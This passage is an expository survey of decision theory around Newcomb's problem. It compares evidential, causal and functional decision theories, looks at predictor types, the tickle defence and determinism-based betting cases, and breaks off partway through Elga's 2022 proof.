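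They classify decision theories partly by how the agent calculates expected value. In evidential theories she conditions on her act, in causal theories she intervenes on a physical variable, and in functional theories she intervenes in a graph that also includes logical dependence. They also classify theories by what the agent evaluates. In updateful theories she evaluates a single act given what she has observed, and in updateless theories she evaluates a whole decision rule without conditioning on her observation. This gives six theories, which they compare on three problems. One is the twin problem, a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent and her opponent run the same source code.

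| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful FDT | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

Updateless CDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem even though the variable it sets, R, is an ordinary physical variable. An agent can therefore one-box by intervention without setting a mathematical function. MacDermott and colleagues also describe a way to measure the effects in principle, by randomly assigning decision rules to similar agents facing the problem and recording what they win.

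Physical and logical interventions have different effects in the twin problem. The shared source code is a common cause of both agents' rules, so physically changing how one copy compiles doesn't affect the other. Under updateless CDT, the agent should therefore defect. Under FDT, the agent imagines that the code compiles differently everywhere, so the twin changes too. MacDermott and colleagues object that nobody can yet say, even in principle, how to discover the effects of such an intervention. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it requires only observed frequencies and seems to disagree with FDT only on problems that may not be well defined, such as the smoking case.

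Updateful FDT is close to Spohn's theory. MacDermott and colleagues obtain its graph by reversing the arrow between rule and act, so that setting the act also changes the rule and, through it, the prediction. This reversed arrow has much the same function as Spohn's shadow arrow.

A theory can also evaluate policies without setting anything upstream of the prediction. Everitt, Leike and Hutter extended EDT and CDT to agents that act repeatedly, treating a policy as a plan for future actions. An evidential agent can condition on her next action or on her whole policy, and the results may differ because the policy can be evidence of more. Everitt and his co-authors therefore find two natural extensions of EDT, but only one of CDT, because intervening on the planned actions removes what they reveal about hidden causes, whether the agent sets the actions singly or together. Setting R favours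 one-boxing only because R influences the prediction.

### Is the upstream variable still open when she chooses?

Two-boxers can accept the figures for setting C or D. If the chooser could select her disposition before the prediction, CDT would also tell her to become a one-boxer, because her disposition would then help to cause the million. Two-boxers deny that she can still select her disposition once the boxes are in front of her.

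Spohn responds to this objection by suggesting that the chooser may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that she discovers the commitment when she deliberates. People have many beliefs they have never thought about, such as that there are no polar bears in Africa, and he thinks they can have decisions of the same kind. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, though not of his account of the toxin puzzle.

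Spohn's argument has a serious weakness. If deliberation only reveals a commitment, the chooser learns the value of D but does not set it. If she instead makes up her mind in front of the boxes, her decision comes after the prediction, and Spohn's own treatment of late decisions implies that she should take both boxes. His argument works best for someone who hears about the problem in advance and settles on one-boxing before the predictor studies her.

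FDT avoids the difficulty over dates because a mathematical function has no date. Yudkowsky and Soares expect critics to say that nobody can control the output of a function. They reply that CDT faces the same difficulty in a deterministic world, where the agent can take only one act but still has to compare several. In their view, any principled objection to controlling the function would apply equally to controlling the act. A two-boxer can respond that the chooser's deliberation causes her act but does not cause the function to have the output it has, just as pressing a calculator's keys does not make 6288 + 1048 equal 7336.

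The objection is strongest when the agent already knows what the predictor did. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, which criticizes Yudkowsky and Soares's article, Schwarz imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. According to FDT, she should refuse, because a person who would refuse is unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz considers this irrelevant because she has already been blackmailed. He adds that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

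Whether FDT tells an agent to refuse blackmail depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts the agent's response. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, exposure would cost the agent $1,000,000. The blackmailer demands $1,000 and makes the threat only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Let e be the probability that she wrongly threatens an agent who would refuse. Refusing then costs e × $1,000,000 on average and paying costs $1,000, so refusing is better only if e is below 0.001.

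*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) presents a harsher case. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, predicted that the agent would take Right and so put the bomb in Left. The predictor left a note saying so, and nobody will ever predict the agent again. FDT recommends Left, because if the agent's function had that output, the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen it and not put a bomb there, and the agent would save $100.

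MacAskill thinks this violates a principle that any decision theory should respect: an agent who knows exactly what each act will bring should choose the best outcome. Defenders of FDT answer that the agent with the bomb is extraordinarily rare, and that a policy of taking Left saves $100 in nearly every other case. Judged before the prediction, that policy is better unless avoiding the death is worth more than $100 divided by the error rate, or $10²⁶. These defenders compare the case to Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver will rescue a man from the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her $1,000 once he is safe, and many people think he should pay even though by then she can no longer abandon him.

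The two sides evaluate the policy from different points in time. FDT's defenders consider all the situations the agent might have faced, while MacAskill considers the one she is in. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who follow FDT get more of what they want, but Schwarz observes that this depends on how one measures success. Among people who see a full transparent box, those who take both boxes do better.

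These examples count against ignoring one's observations, which is a separate question from where to intervene. In the original Newcomb's problem, the box is opaque, so the chooser has no observation to ignore. Updateful FDT takes one box in that case and both boxes when the million is visible. So a person who thinks FDT gives the wrong advice about the bomb can still hold that the opaque case calls for an intervention on the decision procedure.

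### Is this still causal decision theory?

Spohn thinks his theory is a form of causal decision theory (CDT), because every arrow in his reflexive graph represents ordinary causation. He also argues that two-boxing cannot define CDT, since Eells defended two-boxing with a version of evidential decision theory (EDT). Yudkowsky and Soares call functional decision theory (FDT) a cousin of CDT, and MacDermott and colleagues describe FDT as CDT with decision rules in place of acts and logical dependence in place of physical causation.

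Schwarz finds FDT's position unclear. In parts of their article, Yudkowsky and Soares seem to say that the chooser would get the million if she took one box. On that reading, FDT would be a special case of the theories of Stalnaker and of Gibbard and Harper, with an unusual view of what would happen. Schwarz objects that if the opaque box is empty, English speakers would naturally say that she would get nothing by taking it alone. That reading also fails for blackmail, where FDT favours refusing mainly because of situations in which the threat never arrives and the agent has nothing to refuse. He recommends that they drop the claim about what would happen if she acted and speak only of what would happen if FDT had a certain output.

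An orthodox causal theorist can accept that the calculation for an upstream variable correctly describes that variable's effects. She will still say that the chooser's present options are to take one box or two, not to have a different disposition or decision function.

### Supposing that a function has a different output

If the chooser's decision function outputs "one box", then to evaluate two-boxing she has to suppose that the same function outputs "two boxes" for the same input, which is mathematically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

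Mathematicians make false suppositions, usually to refute them, and accept whatever follows. Schwarz points out that if FDT's suppositions worked this way, the theory would be useless, because anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. From the false supposition that the function outputs "two boxes", it would follow that the opaque box is empty and also that it contains a million dollars.

Schwarz argues that if the chooser stops reasoning before she reaches a contradiction, she will remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic while rejecting something that follows from them, so her degrees of belief will no longer obey the laws of probability. But Yudkowsky and Soares support FDT with a theorem of James Joyce's that assumes they do. Schwarz also asks whether the function's outputs for other problems stay fixed. If they do not, FDT may recommend an act because of the advantages of a different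 act in a different problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians can reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may turn out that the conjecture could not have been false. People can also think about how others' predictions of them depend on what they themselves decide. For FDT's formal rule, Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a graph showing what depends on the function. She sets F and follows the arrows, without deriving everything that would follow in arithmetic.

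The graph does prevent the calculation from producing a contradiction. But the recommendation depends on the arrow from F to P, and Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for discovering such arrows from observation and experiment. The comparison with unproved conjectures is also imperfect, because a mathematician who supposes that a conjecture is false does not know whether it is true, while their agent may be nearly certain that her function outputs "one box" and must still evaluate the alternative.

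They argue that CDT relies on impossibilities too. When a two-boxer faces a perfect predictor and asks what she would have won by taking one box, she imagines that the predictor erred. This error contradicts the description of the case but not arithmetic, so the usual theories of counterfactuals can handle it.

Schwarz suggests a more modest supposition, that the chooser is the kind of agent who takes one box in this problem. Even if she is not that kind of agent, she could have been, so she can suppose it without contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered an agent who asks what would happen if she used a different function, but they rejected the idea because she would have to imagine that the predictor treats her actual function as if it behaved like the other one. If we suppose instead that she had been a different kind of agent all along, the predictor would have studied that agent,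 and ordinary causation would explain the changed forecast. This amounts to setting C. It does not give FDT's result for the twin, because the twin's rule would stay the same, and a two-boxer will again say that C is already settled.

Setting a function's output everywhere it is computed can also change too much. Schwarz imagines a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even in misery. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than a man in his position who follows CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares claim superiority for FDT only in "fair" problems, where outcomes depend only on the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand. They admit they have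 no precise definition of fairness, so it is unclear whether this case is an exception.

MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which function a physical system computes. He describes a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly where ours doesn't. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same thing in both countries, but the same function if the foreign sign marks positive numbers. The same question arises about whether the predictor's model and the chooser compute the same function, and FDT's advice depends on the answer.

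Many predictors would not need such a model. If Scots tended to one-box and the English to two-box, a predictor could do better than chance by asking where people came from. MacAskill argues that FDT would treat this as a mere statistical correlation and recommend two-boxing. The researcher Abram Demski suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept this result. MacAskill replied that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing did not seem to depend on whether the predictor simulated the chooser or used some other method.

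## Would the prediction stay accurate if the choice were set from outside?

A predictor that asks people where they come from could have the same record as one that simulates their reasoning. Their accuracy would differ only if something changed the way people choose. A predictor's accuracy under intervention is how often it would be right if something outside the model set the choice. Someone who believes that her choice is an intervention should expect the predictor to do no better than chance with her. If she wants to intervene on her decision procedure instead, she needs a predictor whose forecast would change with the procedure.

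A 99% record with ordinary choices does not by itself tell us the accuracy under intervention. Suppose the act has no effect on the prediction, as in the worked example. Setting the act then leaves the probability of each forecast where it was:

Pr(P=1 | do(A=1)) + Pr(P=2 | do(A=2)) = Pr(P=1) + Pr(P=2) = 1

If the act doesn't affect the prediction, the predictor's accuracy for people set to take one box and its accuracy for people set to take both must add up to 100%. If we set half the people each way, the predictor will be right about half of them, however good its record. But if the act does affect the prediction, both accuracies can stay at 99%. We can't tell which case holds from records of ordinary choices.

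### Four predictors

The least mysterious predictor uses age and background. In its graph, a person's background G has one arrow to her choice and another to the prediction. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) works out how someone could build such a predictor today. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. A predictor who forecasts the more common choice in each category is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make these rates equal, the predictor can forecast one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and a random 14% of the larger one. It is then right about 77% of both groups, which is easily accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing.

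This predictor forecasts one-boxing for about 31% of people. If we set everyone's choice, it will be right about 31% of the people made to take one box and 69% of those made to take both. Setting the decision procedure instead would not make it more accurate, because teaching someone to one-box doesn't change the traits the predictor uses, such as age and birthplace.

Neal also distinguishes a predictor's accuracy across people in general from its accuracy for a particular person, given what she knows. In one story he discusses, the predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. She knows that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. She learns nothing more from her own choice, and she should take both boxes under both EDT and CDT. The general accuracy applies to her if she cannot tell which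 category she is in, for example because the categories depend on gene variants. Neal thinks she should still take both boxes in that case, contrary to EDT.

Another kind of predictor, like the cerebroscope in the toxin puzzle, reads an intention that the chooser has already formed. The intention N causes both the act and the prediction. Setting the act from outside cuts it off from N and reduces the predictor to chance. Setting the decision procedure preserves the predictor's accuracy if it happens early enough to shape the intention, but not if it happens after the reading. Neal mentions Peter Slezak's proposal to use brain recordings that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it, but dismisses the proposal because nobody can deliberate in that time. With a longer gap, the chooser can change her mind, so the predictor's accuracy depends on how rarely people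 do.

The predictor simulates the chooser's decision procedure, F, in advance. F causes both the act and the prediction, so changing F before the simulation changes both, and the predictor stays 99% accurate. If something moves the chooser's hand instead, the prediction still matches what F would have chosen, but it may not match what her hand does.

Neal argues that nearly perfect prediction would require simulating a person's thoughts. If functionalism is right, and mental states are defined by what they do rather than what they are made of, the simulated person would be conscious and could not tell that she was a simulation. He concludes that CDT then recommends one-boxing, because the chooser may be the simulation. In the graph, the simulation's choice comes before anyone fills the box and helps determine what goes in it. A critic can reject functionalism, or ask why a simulated chooser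 should care how much money someone else receives.

The remaining predictor receives a signal from the future act, so its graph has an arrow from A to P. Whatever sets the act also changes the prediction, so the accuracy stays at 99%. CDT recommends one-boxing here without any change to its rule, because one-boxing causes the million to be in the box. Neal excludes this predictor from Newcomb's problem, as most philosophers do.

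Schmidt (1998), in *Newcomb's Paradox Realized with Backward Causation*, describes a case that can look like this one. Minute beings measure the particles in a player's body and surroundings so precisely that they can calculate his behaviour 24 hours ahead. Nothing travels back in time, but Schmidt argues that the player could reasonably think his choice influences the earlier prediction. He allows that in other senses of "causation" it does not. Intervention gives one such sense, because if something the beings had not measured changed the player's choice at the last moment, their forecast would stay the same and be wrong.

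The table assumes that every predictor is right about 99% of ordinary choices, though one that relies on background information would probably be less accurate. It also assumes that the choice is set each way for equal numbers of people.

| What the predictor uses | Act set | Procedure set before the prediction | Fair coin decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and background | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| An intention already formed | 50% | 99% | 50% |
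| A simulation of the procedure | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| A signal from the act | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The intention reader and the simulator differ when the chooser changes her mind after the prediction. The simulator can follow her reasoning through to the end, while the intention reader has only the intention she had when it made the prediction.

### When a coin decides

A chooser can make her act independent of her disposition by letting a coin decide. Her disposition may explain why she uses the coin, but not how it lands. In a case Gallow discusses, she must drink one of two vials, and a predictor has poisoned the one he expects her to choose. He is right about 60% of choices but cannot foresee a coin toss, so she has a 40% chance of survival if she chooses for herself and a 50% chance if she pays a trivial sum to follow a coin. CDT forbids the payment, because someone who is equally likely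 to choose either vial should think each one 50% likely to be safe. James Joyce defends this verdict, but Gallow is not convinced.

Nozick's predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone he expects to randomise, so he needs to foresee only that a player will toss a coin, not how it will land. If he foresees the toss, she gets nothing when she takes only the opaque box and $1,000 when she takes both, which averages $500 with a fair coin.

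Neal finds Nozick's rule unmotivated and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms. But the rule does prevent one way of beating the predictor. Suppose the predictor fills the box whenever the chooser is more likely than not to take it alone. If she takes it alone with probability 0.51, the box is always full, and 49% of the time she also collects the extra $1,000, for an average of $1,000,490.

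Another way to prevent this is to make the forecast vary smoothly with her probability of one-boxing, p. A paper on learning algorithms, *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), uses a predictor with accuracy α that reads the agent's policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability:

Pr(P=1) = p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

With α = 0.99, an agent who always takes one box finds the opaque box full 99% of the time, and an agent who always takes both finds it full 1% of the time. An agent who tosses a fair coin to decide finds it full half the time, whichever way the coin falls. Raising p by one percentage point adds $9,800 to an agent's average winnings from the opaque box and costs her $10 from the visible one, so she does best by always taking one box.

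A predictor could foresee some choices that feel random to the chooser. Neal's example is someone who takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She does not know whether the sum is even until she adds them up, but a simulator could do the sum first. Schmidt's beings could also calculate how an ordinary coin would land.

Neal uses randomisation to show how accuracy can disappear for a particular chooser. In his example, half the people take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart forecasts each group's more likely act and is right 80% of the time. But once a woman has settled on the probability of 0.8, she can infer that the predictor forecast one-boxing, which will be right if her randomiser selects one box and wrong if it selects two. Her act is no longer evidence about the opaque box,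 so even under EDT she should ignore the randomiser and take both boxes.

### The tickle defence

Eells's 1982 defence of EDT, known as the tickle defence, appeals to the chooser's self-knowledge and relies on a similar effect. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the name with a chooser who feels a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she has noticed whether the tickle is there, it screens off her choice from the contents of the box, meaning that her choice gives her no further evidence about the money. EDT therefore agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes.

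Real choosers have no such tickle, but Eells thought the fact that they have certain beliefs and desires could serve as a substitute, which he called a metatickle. He assumed that any common cause of the act and the prediction affects a rational person's act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act seem best. So if she knows what she believes and wants, her act gives her no further evidence about the common cause.

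Suppose a predictor reads people's inclinations correctly 99% of the time, and 95% of people follow their inclinations. It then predicts about 94% of choices correctly (0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941). A chooser who does not know her inclination should treat taking one box as good evidence that it contains the million. But if she notices an inclination to take one box, the box is full with probability 0.99 whatever she does next. One-boxing then has an expected value of $990,000, and two-boxing $991,000. If she notices the opposite inclination, the expected values are $10,000 and $11,000. Under EDT, she should take both boxes in either case.

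The defence fails against the predictor in Stern's reply, which also tracks whether the chooser follows her inclination. Suppose this predictor is right 90% of the time about what people finally do, whatever their inclination. A chooser who feels drawn to one box then expects $900,000 from taking it and $101,000 from taking both, so noticing her inclination has not removed the correlation between her choice and the prediction. EDT recommends two-boxing only if, given what she knows about herself, the probability of a full box is less than 0.001 higher when she takes one box than when she takes both.

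How well the defence works therefore depends on the predictor. It succeeds if the predictor reads only an intention she can notice, or uses her background and that background affects her act only through inclinations she can notice. A simulator is harder for the defence to handle, because it also simulates what she does after noticing an early inclination. If the predictor receives a signal from the act itself, no inclination can screen off the correlation between the act and the prediction.

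Knowing one's own mind is a demanding condition too. In a passage that appears in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, Eells requires the decision maker to monitor her deliberation so that she knows her beliefs and desires. Huttegger objects that Eells does not make clear whether these are the beliefs and desires she starts with or ones she acquires while deliberating. Richard Jeffrey chose the final ones because she acts on those.

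People also make mistakes in carrying out what they decide. Even if a decision provides no further evidence about the box, the act may, because the predictor might be able to foresee such a mistake. According to *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, a defender of EDT needs a further assumption about these mistakes to move from decisions to acts. Eells's original argument also assumed that a common cause screens off its effects from each other. Eells and Sober later defended EDT without that assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, relying on claims about rational deliberation.

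### Setting the theory people follow

Setting a person's act is one way to test a predictor, and changing how she makes decisions is another. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, imagines a policy-maker who could get a whole population to follow one decision theory, perhaps through education, and asks which theory would make people best off. His equations for Newcomb's problem, with some letters changed to match the earlier graph, are:

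G := f(error)

T := f(G, error)

M := f(G, T, error)

P := f(G, T, error)

A := f(G, T, M, error)

V := $1,000 if A=2, plus $1,000,000 if P=1

T is the decision theory a person follows, M is her model of the world, and G is everything else the predictor uses, such as age, sex and education. Each f is a separate function that Sjölander leaves unspecified. The sign ":=" means that the variables on the right cause the one on the left.

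The equation for the prediction, P, contains the theory a person follows, T, but not her act, A. The act comes too late to affect the prediction, but the theory might show in her eye movements, body language or brain activity. Sjölander considers this arrow from theory to prediction the most important feature of the model.

A theory's score is the average payoff when the policy-maker sets T to that theory for everyone. Sjölander assumes that people have correct models of the population, that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, and that theories recommending the same act have the same effect on the prediction. Everyone takes both boxes under CDT and one box under EDT. Let Δ be the difference that the theory makes to the probability of a two-boxing forecast:

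Δ = Pr(P=2 | do(T=CDT)) − Pr(P=2 | do(T=EDT))

CDT's score minus EDT's score = $1,000 − Δ × $1,000,000

CDT therefore outperforms EDT only if Δ is below the ratio of the two prizes, $1,000/$1,000,000 = 0.001. If the predictor uses only age and background, Δ is 0 and CDT earns $1,000 more on average. If the predictor simulates people's reasoning and is right 99% of the time, Δ is 0.98 and EDT earns $979,000 more on average. Both predictors could be equally accurate with ordinary choosers.

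Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, in which an agent maximises her own payoff under an intervention rather than the population's average. He proves that it is the best theory by his measure if people's models are correct and the theory they follow affects their payoffs only through their acts. In Newcomb's problem, it recommends two-boxing and scores the same as CDT. The proof does not apply there if the theory an agent follows affects the prediction, because the theory can then change the contents of the box independently of her act.

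Scoring theories by interventions does not require the policy-maker to assume the point in dispute, that causal effects are what matter. A policy-maker who follows CDT will evaluate policies by their effects, including effects on later predictions. One who follows EDT will get the same figures, provided her choice of policy is not evidence about the backgrounds of the people it applies to. Both should therefore promote EDT when Δ is 0.98.

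The dispute returns when one person faces the boxes. A two-boxer can agree that the policy-maker should promote EDT and still point out that the chooser's own box is already full or empty. A one-boxer can object to the score when Δ is 0. In the ordinary population, followers of EDT usually find the million, because the same background that led them to EDT also led the predictor to forecast one-boxing. If the one-boxer conditions on T instead of setting it, EDT comes out far ahead. Whether to condition on the theory or set it is the same disagreement as before about a different variable, and Sjölander's measure cannot settle it for her.

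CDT's $1,000 lead when Δ is 0 also depends on what the followers of EDT know. In Sjölander's model, their beliefs match the correlations in the population without the policy. But the policy makes people's theories independent of their backgrounds. Someone who knew that the policy-maker had assigned her EDT, and that the predictor used only her background, might no longer regard her choice as evidence about the box. If so, she would take both boxes, and EDT would score as well as CDT.

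In an appendix, Sjölander considers theories under which people should randomise. Randomising can have a higher average payoff than always taking one box or always taking two if the risk of a two-boxing forecast rises slowly at first, then faster, as the chooser becomes more likely to two-box. Suppose a predictor runs two independent simulations and leaves the box empty only if both take two boxes. If the chooser two-boxes with probability r, the box is empty with probability r². Her average payoff is highest at r = 0.0005, where it is $1,000,000.25, 25 cents more than from always taking one box. Neal also finds that randomising may be best against a predictor who runs several unreliable simulations.

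### An experiment to tell the predictors apart

An experimenter could find out which kind of predictor she has by asking it to write down and seal a forecast for each person. She would check the forecasts rather than the contents of the boxes, because Nozick's rule leaves the box empty for anyone the predictor expects to randomise, whatever outcome it forecasts.

She could then assign people at random to three groups. In one group, after the forecast is sealed, a device driven by radioactive decay selects each person's act, and everybody complies. Only a predictor who receives a signal from the act should still be right 99% of the time. An ordinary coin toss would be a weaker test, because beings like Schmidt's could calculate how the coin would land.

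In another group, a teacher trains each person before the forecast to follow a one-boxing or two-boxing rule, chosen at random. MacDermott and colleagues suggested a similar random assignment of decision rules. A predictor who uses only age and background should do no better than chance in this group, while the other three predictors should remain accurate.

After the forecast, people in the remaining group open a letter containing a new and very persuasive argument for one of the two choices. The experimenter picks the letter at random and shows the predictor a copy in advance. A simulator can include the letter in its simulation, but an intention reader cannot use it this way because the letter has not yet affected the person's intention.

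Twenty people in each group would be enough to distinguish 99% accuracy from chance, since a predictor with a 50% success rate would get at least 19 out of 20 right only about once in 50,000 attempts. Testing whether Δ is below Sjölander's threshold of 0.001 would take far more people. If about half the forecasts were for two-boxing, the experimenter would need about two million people trained in each rule to estimate Δ with a standard error of 0.0005.

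## Does determinism rule out interventions by agents?

If determinism is true, the state of the world at any one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes what happens at every other time. Every human choice, and even the output of a device driven by radioactive decay, would then follow from events in the distant past. If an intervention had to be an event without causes, a deterministic world would contain no interventions.

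### Exogenous and uncaused

An intervention has to come from outside the model, independently of the variable's usual causes, but it can have causes of its own. A variable is exogenous if it has no causes in the model. Every usable model has at least one, because in a graph without loops the arrows have to start somewhere. In the worked example C is exogenous, although a real person's disposition comes from her genes and upbringing. Adding upbringing to the graph would make C no longer exogenous without changing anything about the chooser.

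The coin toss in a drug trial shows why this weaker condition is enough. In a deterministic world, the force of the thumb and the movement of the air determine how the coin lands. The trial still works because they don't otherwise affect the patients' health, though a common cause of the toss and the patients' recovery would spoil it. Determinism would exclude interventions only from a model that contained the complete state of the world at some earlier time, and nobody uses such a model.

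James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that interventions need not be physically possible. We need only be able to conceive of one coherently and have some basis, such as a well-supported theory, for working out what would follow. For example, the moon causes the tides, even if no physically possible process could move the moon without also affecting the tides in some other way. On this view, a deterministic world can contain causes that nobody could ever intervene on.

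In *Causation, Free Will, and Naturalism*, Ismael uses causal models to answer the worry that the distant past compels us to act as we do. The fundamental laws of Newtonian physics relate the state of the whole world at one time to its state at another, and work equally well in both directions of time. We cannot learn from them alone what would happen if one local variable changed while its past stayed the same. Causal models add this information. Ismael stresses that no variable is actually cut off from its causes, so the added information concerns hypothetical cases that the laws do not cover. The laws and the causal model therefore cannot contradict each other, and almost any set of such laws is compatible with several causal models that predict different results for the same intervention.

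Her example is a car engine. If the engine were a closed universe and we only wanted to predict it, laws for the whole engine would be enough. A mechanic also needs to know what will happen if he adjusts one part. He can treat his adjustment as coming from outside the engine, although it has causes in the wider world.

Ismael notes that in many interactions, voluntary action breaks the correlation between a variable and its earlier causes. A mechanic's reasons for turning a screw usually have nothing to do with the engine's past. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has studied the chooser's reasons, so her choice may fail to be an intervention whether or not determinism is true.

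### Betting on the past

Determinism makes a different difficulty for CDT, because it allows someone to offer a bet on the causes of the very act by which the agent accepts the bet. In an example from Ahmed (2010), in *Causal Decision Theory Is False*, Suzie must either raise her hand or lower it. She believes that the distant past and the laws determine which she will do, and also that she will do it freely. Let P be the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. Raising her hand accepts Bet 1, and lowering it accepts Bet 2. Both are bets on P:

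| | P true | P false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise) | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 (lower) | wins $1 | loses $10 |

CDT reaches its advice in four steps:

1. P depends on the state of the world in 10 million BC, which Suzie cannot influence.
2. She should therefore hold that state fixed when she compares the two acts, so P has the same probability, q, under both.
3. Bet 1 is worth q × $10 − (1 − q) × $1 = 11q − 1 dollars, and Bet 2 is worth q × $1 − (1 − q) × $10 = 11q − 10 dollars.
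4. Bet 1 is $9 better whatever q is, so she should raise her hand.

But Suzie knows that if she raises her hand, the past and the laws determined that she would, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, P is true and she wins $1. CDT recommends a bet she is certain to lose over one she is certain to win.

The error, if it is one, comes from step 2. Bet 1 can win $10 only in a world where the past and the actual laws lead to Suzie lowering her hand and she raises it anyway. Lewis's smallest departure from actuality allows this through a small violation of law, and surgery on a causal graph allows it by deleting the arrow from the past to her hand. Ahmed therefore describes Bet 1 as a 10-to-1 bet that the laws of nature will fail in the next few minutes, although Suzie is certain they won't.

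A causal decision theorist might reply that Newcomb's problem with an infallible predictor already has this structure, and that she has come to accept two-boxing there. Ahmed answers that many thoughtful people two-box even against an infallible predictor, whereas everyone he informally asked about Suzie, in seminars and pubs, preferred Bet 2. He also points out that believing in a supernatural predictor would be odd, while many sensible people believe in determinism.

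Another reply is that a cause is anything an agent can use to control its effects. On this view, Suzie influences the distant past by moving her hand, so CDT would recommend Bet 2. Ahmed thinks that a theory is no longer a theory of causation if it implies that every human act affects all the causes that determine it.

Denying that determined acts are free doesn't help much either, because a similar bet is possible under laws that involve chance. Suppose that Bet 1 now wins $3 or loses $1, Bet 2 wins $1 or loses $3, and both win if the world was in a certain state long ago. The laws make that state 20% likely if the agent takes Bet 1 and 80% likely if she takes Bet 2. CDT recommends Bet 1 because it is $2 better whichever state the world was in. On average, though, people who take Bet 1 lose 20 cents and people who take Bet 2 win 20 cents.

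### Betting on the laws

Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* states the difficulty briefly and informally. An agent can't influence the past or the laws of nature, so it seems that she should hold both fixed when comparing her options. But under determinism, the actual past and laws are together compatible with only one of her acts. To evaluate any other act, she has to let either the past or the laws vary.

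Lewis's theory lets the laws vary, and Ahmed constructed a second case against it in *Causal Decision Theory: A Counterexample* (2013). Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, gives a version in which D is the proposition that certain deterministic regularities are laws without exceptions. The agent's evidence favours D. She can affirm D by raising her hand or deny it by not raising it, and she cares only about being right:

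| | D true | D false |
|---|---|---|
| Affirm D | 1 | 0 |
| Deny D | 0 | 1 |

It seems obvious that she should affirm D. To see why CDT disagrees when combined with Lewis's theory, suppose first that D is true and that she will in fact affirm it. If she had denied it instead, the past would have been the same, so D would have been false and her denial correct. Now suppose that D is true and that she will in fact deny it. If she had affirmed it, D would again have been false, and her affirmation would have been wrong. What each act would achieve is therefore:

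| | If she affirmed D | If she denied D |
|---|---|---|
| D true, and she will affirm it | 1 | 1 |
| D true, and she will deny it | 0 | 0 |
| D false | 0 | 1 |

Denying D is at least as good as affirming it in every row and better in the last. If she is 90% confident of D and thinks she is equally likely to affirm or deny it, affirming is worth 0.45 and denying 0.55.

CDT could instead hold the laws fixed and let the past vary, as some philosophers' theories of conditionals do. Raising her hand would then have required a slightly different past, perhaps only in microscopic details. This gives the intuitive verdict in both of Ahmed's cases, but Kment shows in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that it fails in a third. In that case, Suzie's proposition concerns the actual state of the world yesterday at noon, combined with whatever laws hold, so its truth depends on the laws. If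 CDT holds the laws fixed, the same four steps lead Suzie to the losing bet.

### Elga's proof

In a 2022 article in *Analysis*, Elga shows that no choice of what to hold fixed can satisfy the causal decision theorist. The result covers every theory on which the value of an act is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that the agent performs the act. These theories include EDT and the causal theories of Gibbard and Harper and of Lewis.

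The proof combines betting on the laws with a case Elga calls "Newcomb on the past". Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She would love H to be true, which is worth M to her, and she slightly prefers not to raise her hand, which is worth T:

| | H true | H false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | M | 0 |
| Don't raise | M + T | T |

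This is the payoff table of Newcomb's problem, with H in place of the full box. A causal decision theorist should therefore say that the agent ought not to raise her hand, however large M is.

Write Pr_R for her probabilities on the supposition that she raises her hand and Pr_N for her probabilities on the supposition that she doesn't. The two verdicts then require:

- Betting on the laws: Pr_R(D) > Pr_N(not D), because affirming D must be worth more than denying it.
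- Newcomb on the past: Pr_N(H) ≥ Pr_R(H). If raising her hand made H even slightly more probable, a large enough M would make it the better act.

The meaning of H supplies two more facts. If D is true and she raises her hand, H must be true, so Pr_R(D) ≤ Pr_R(H). If H is true and she doesn't raise her hand, D must be false, so Pr_N(H) ≤ Pr_N(not D). Putting these together gives:

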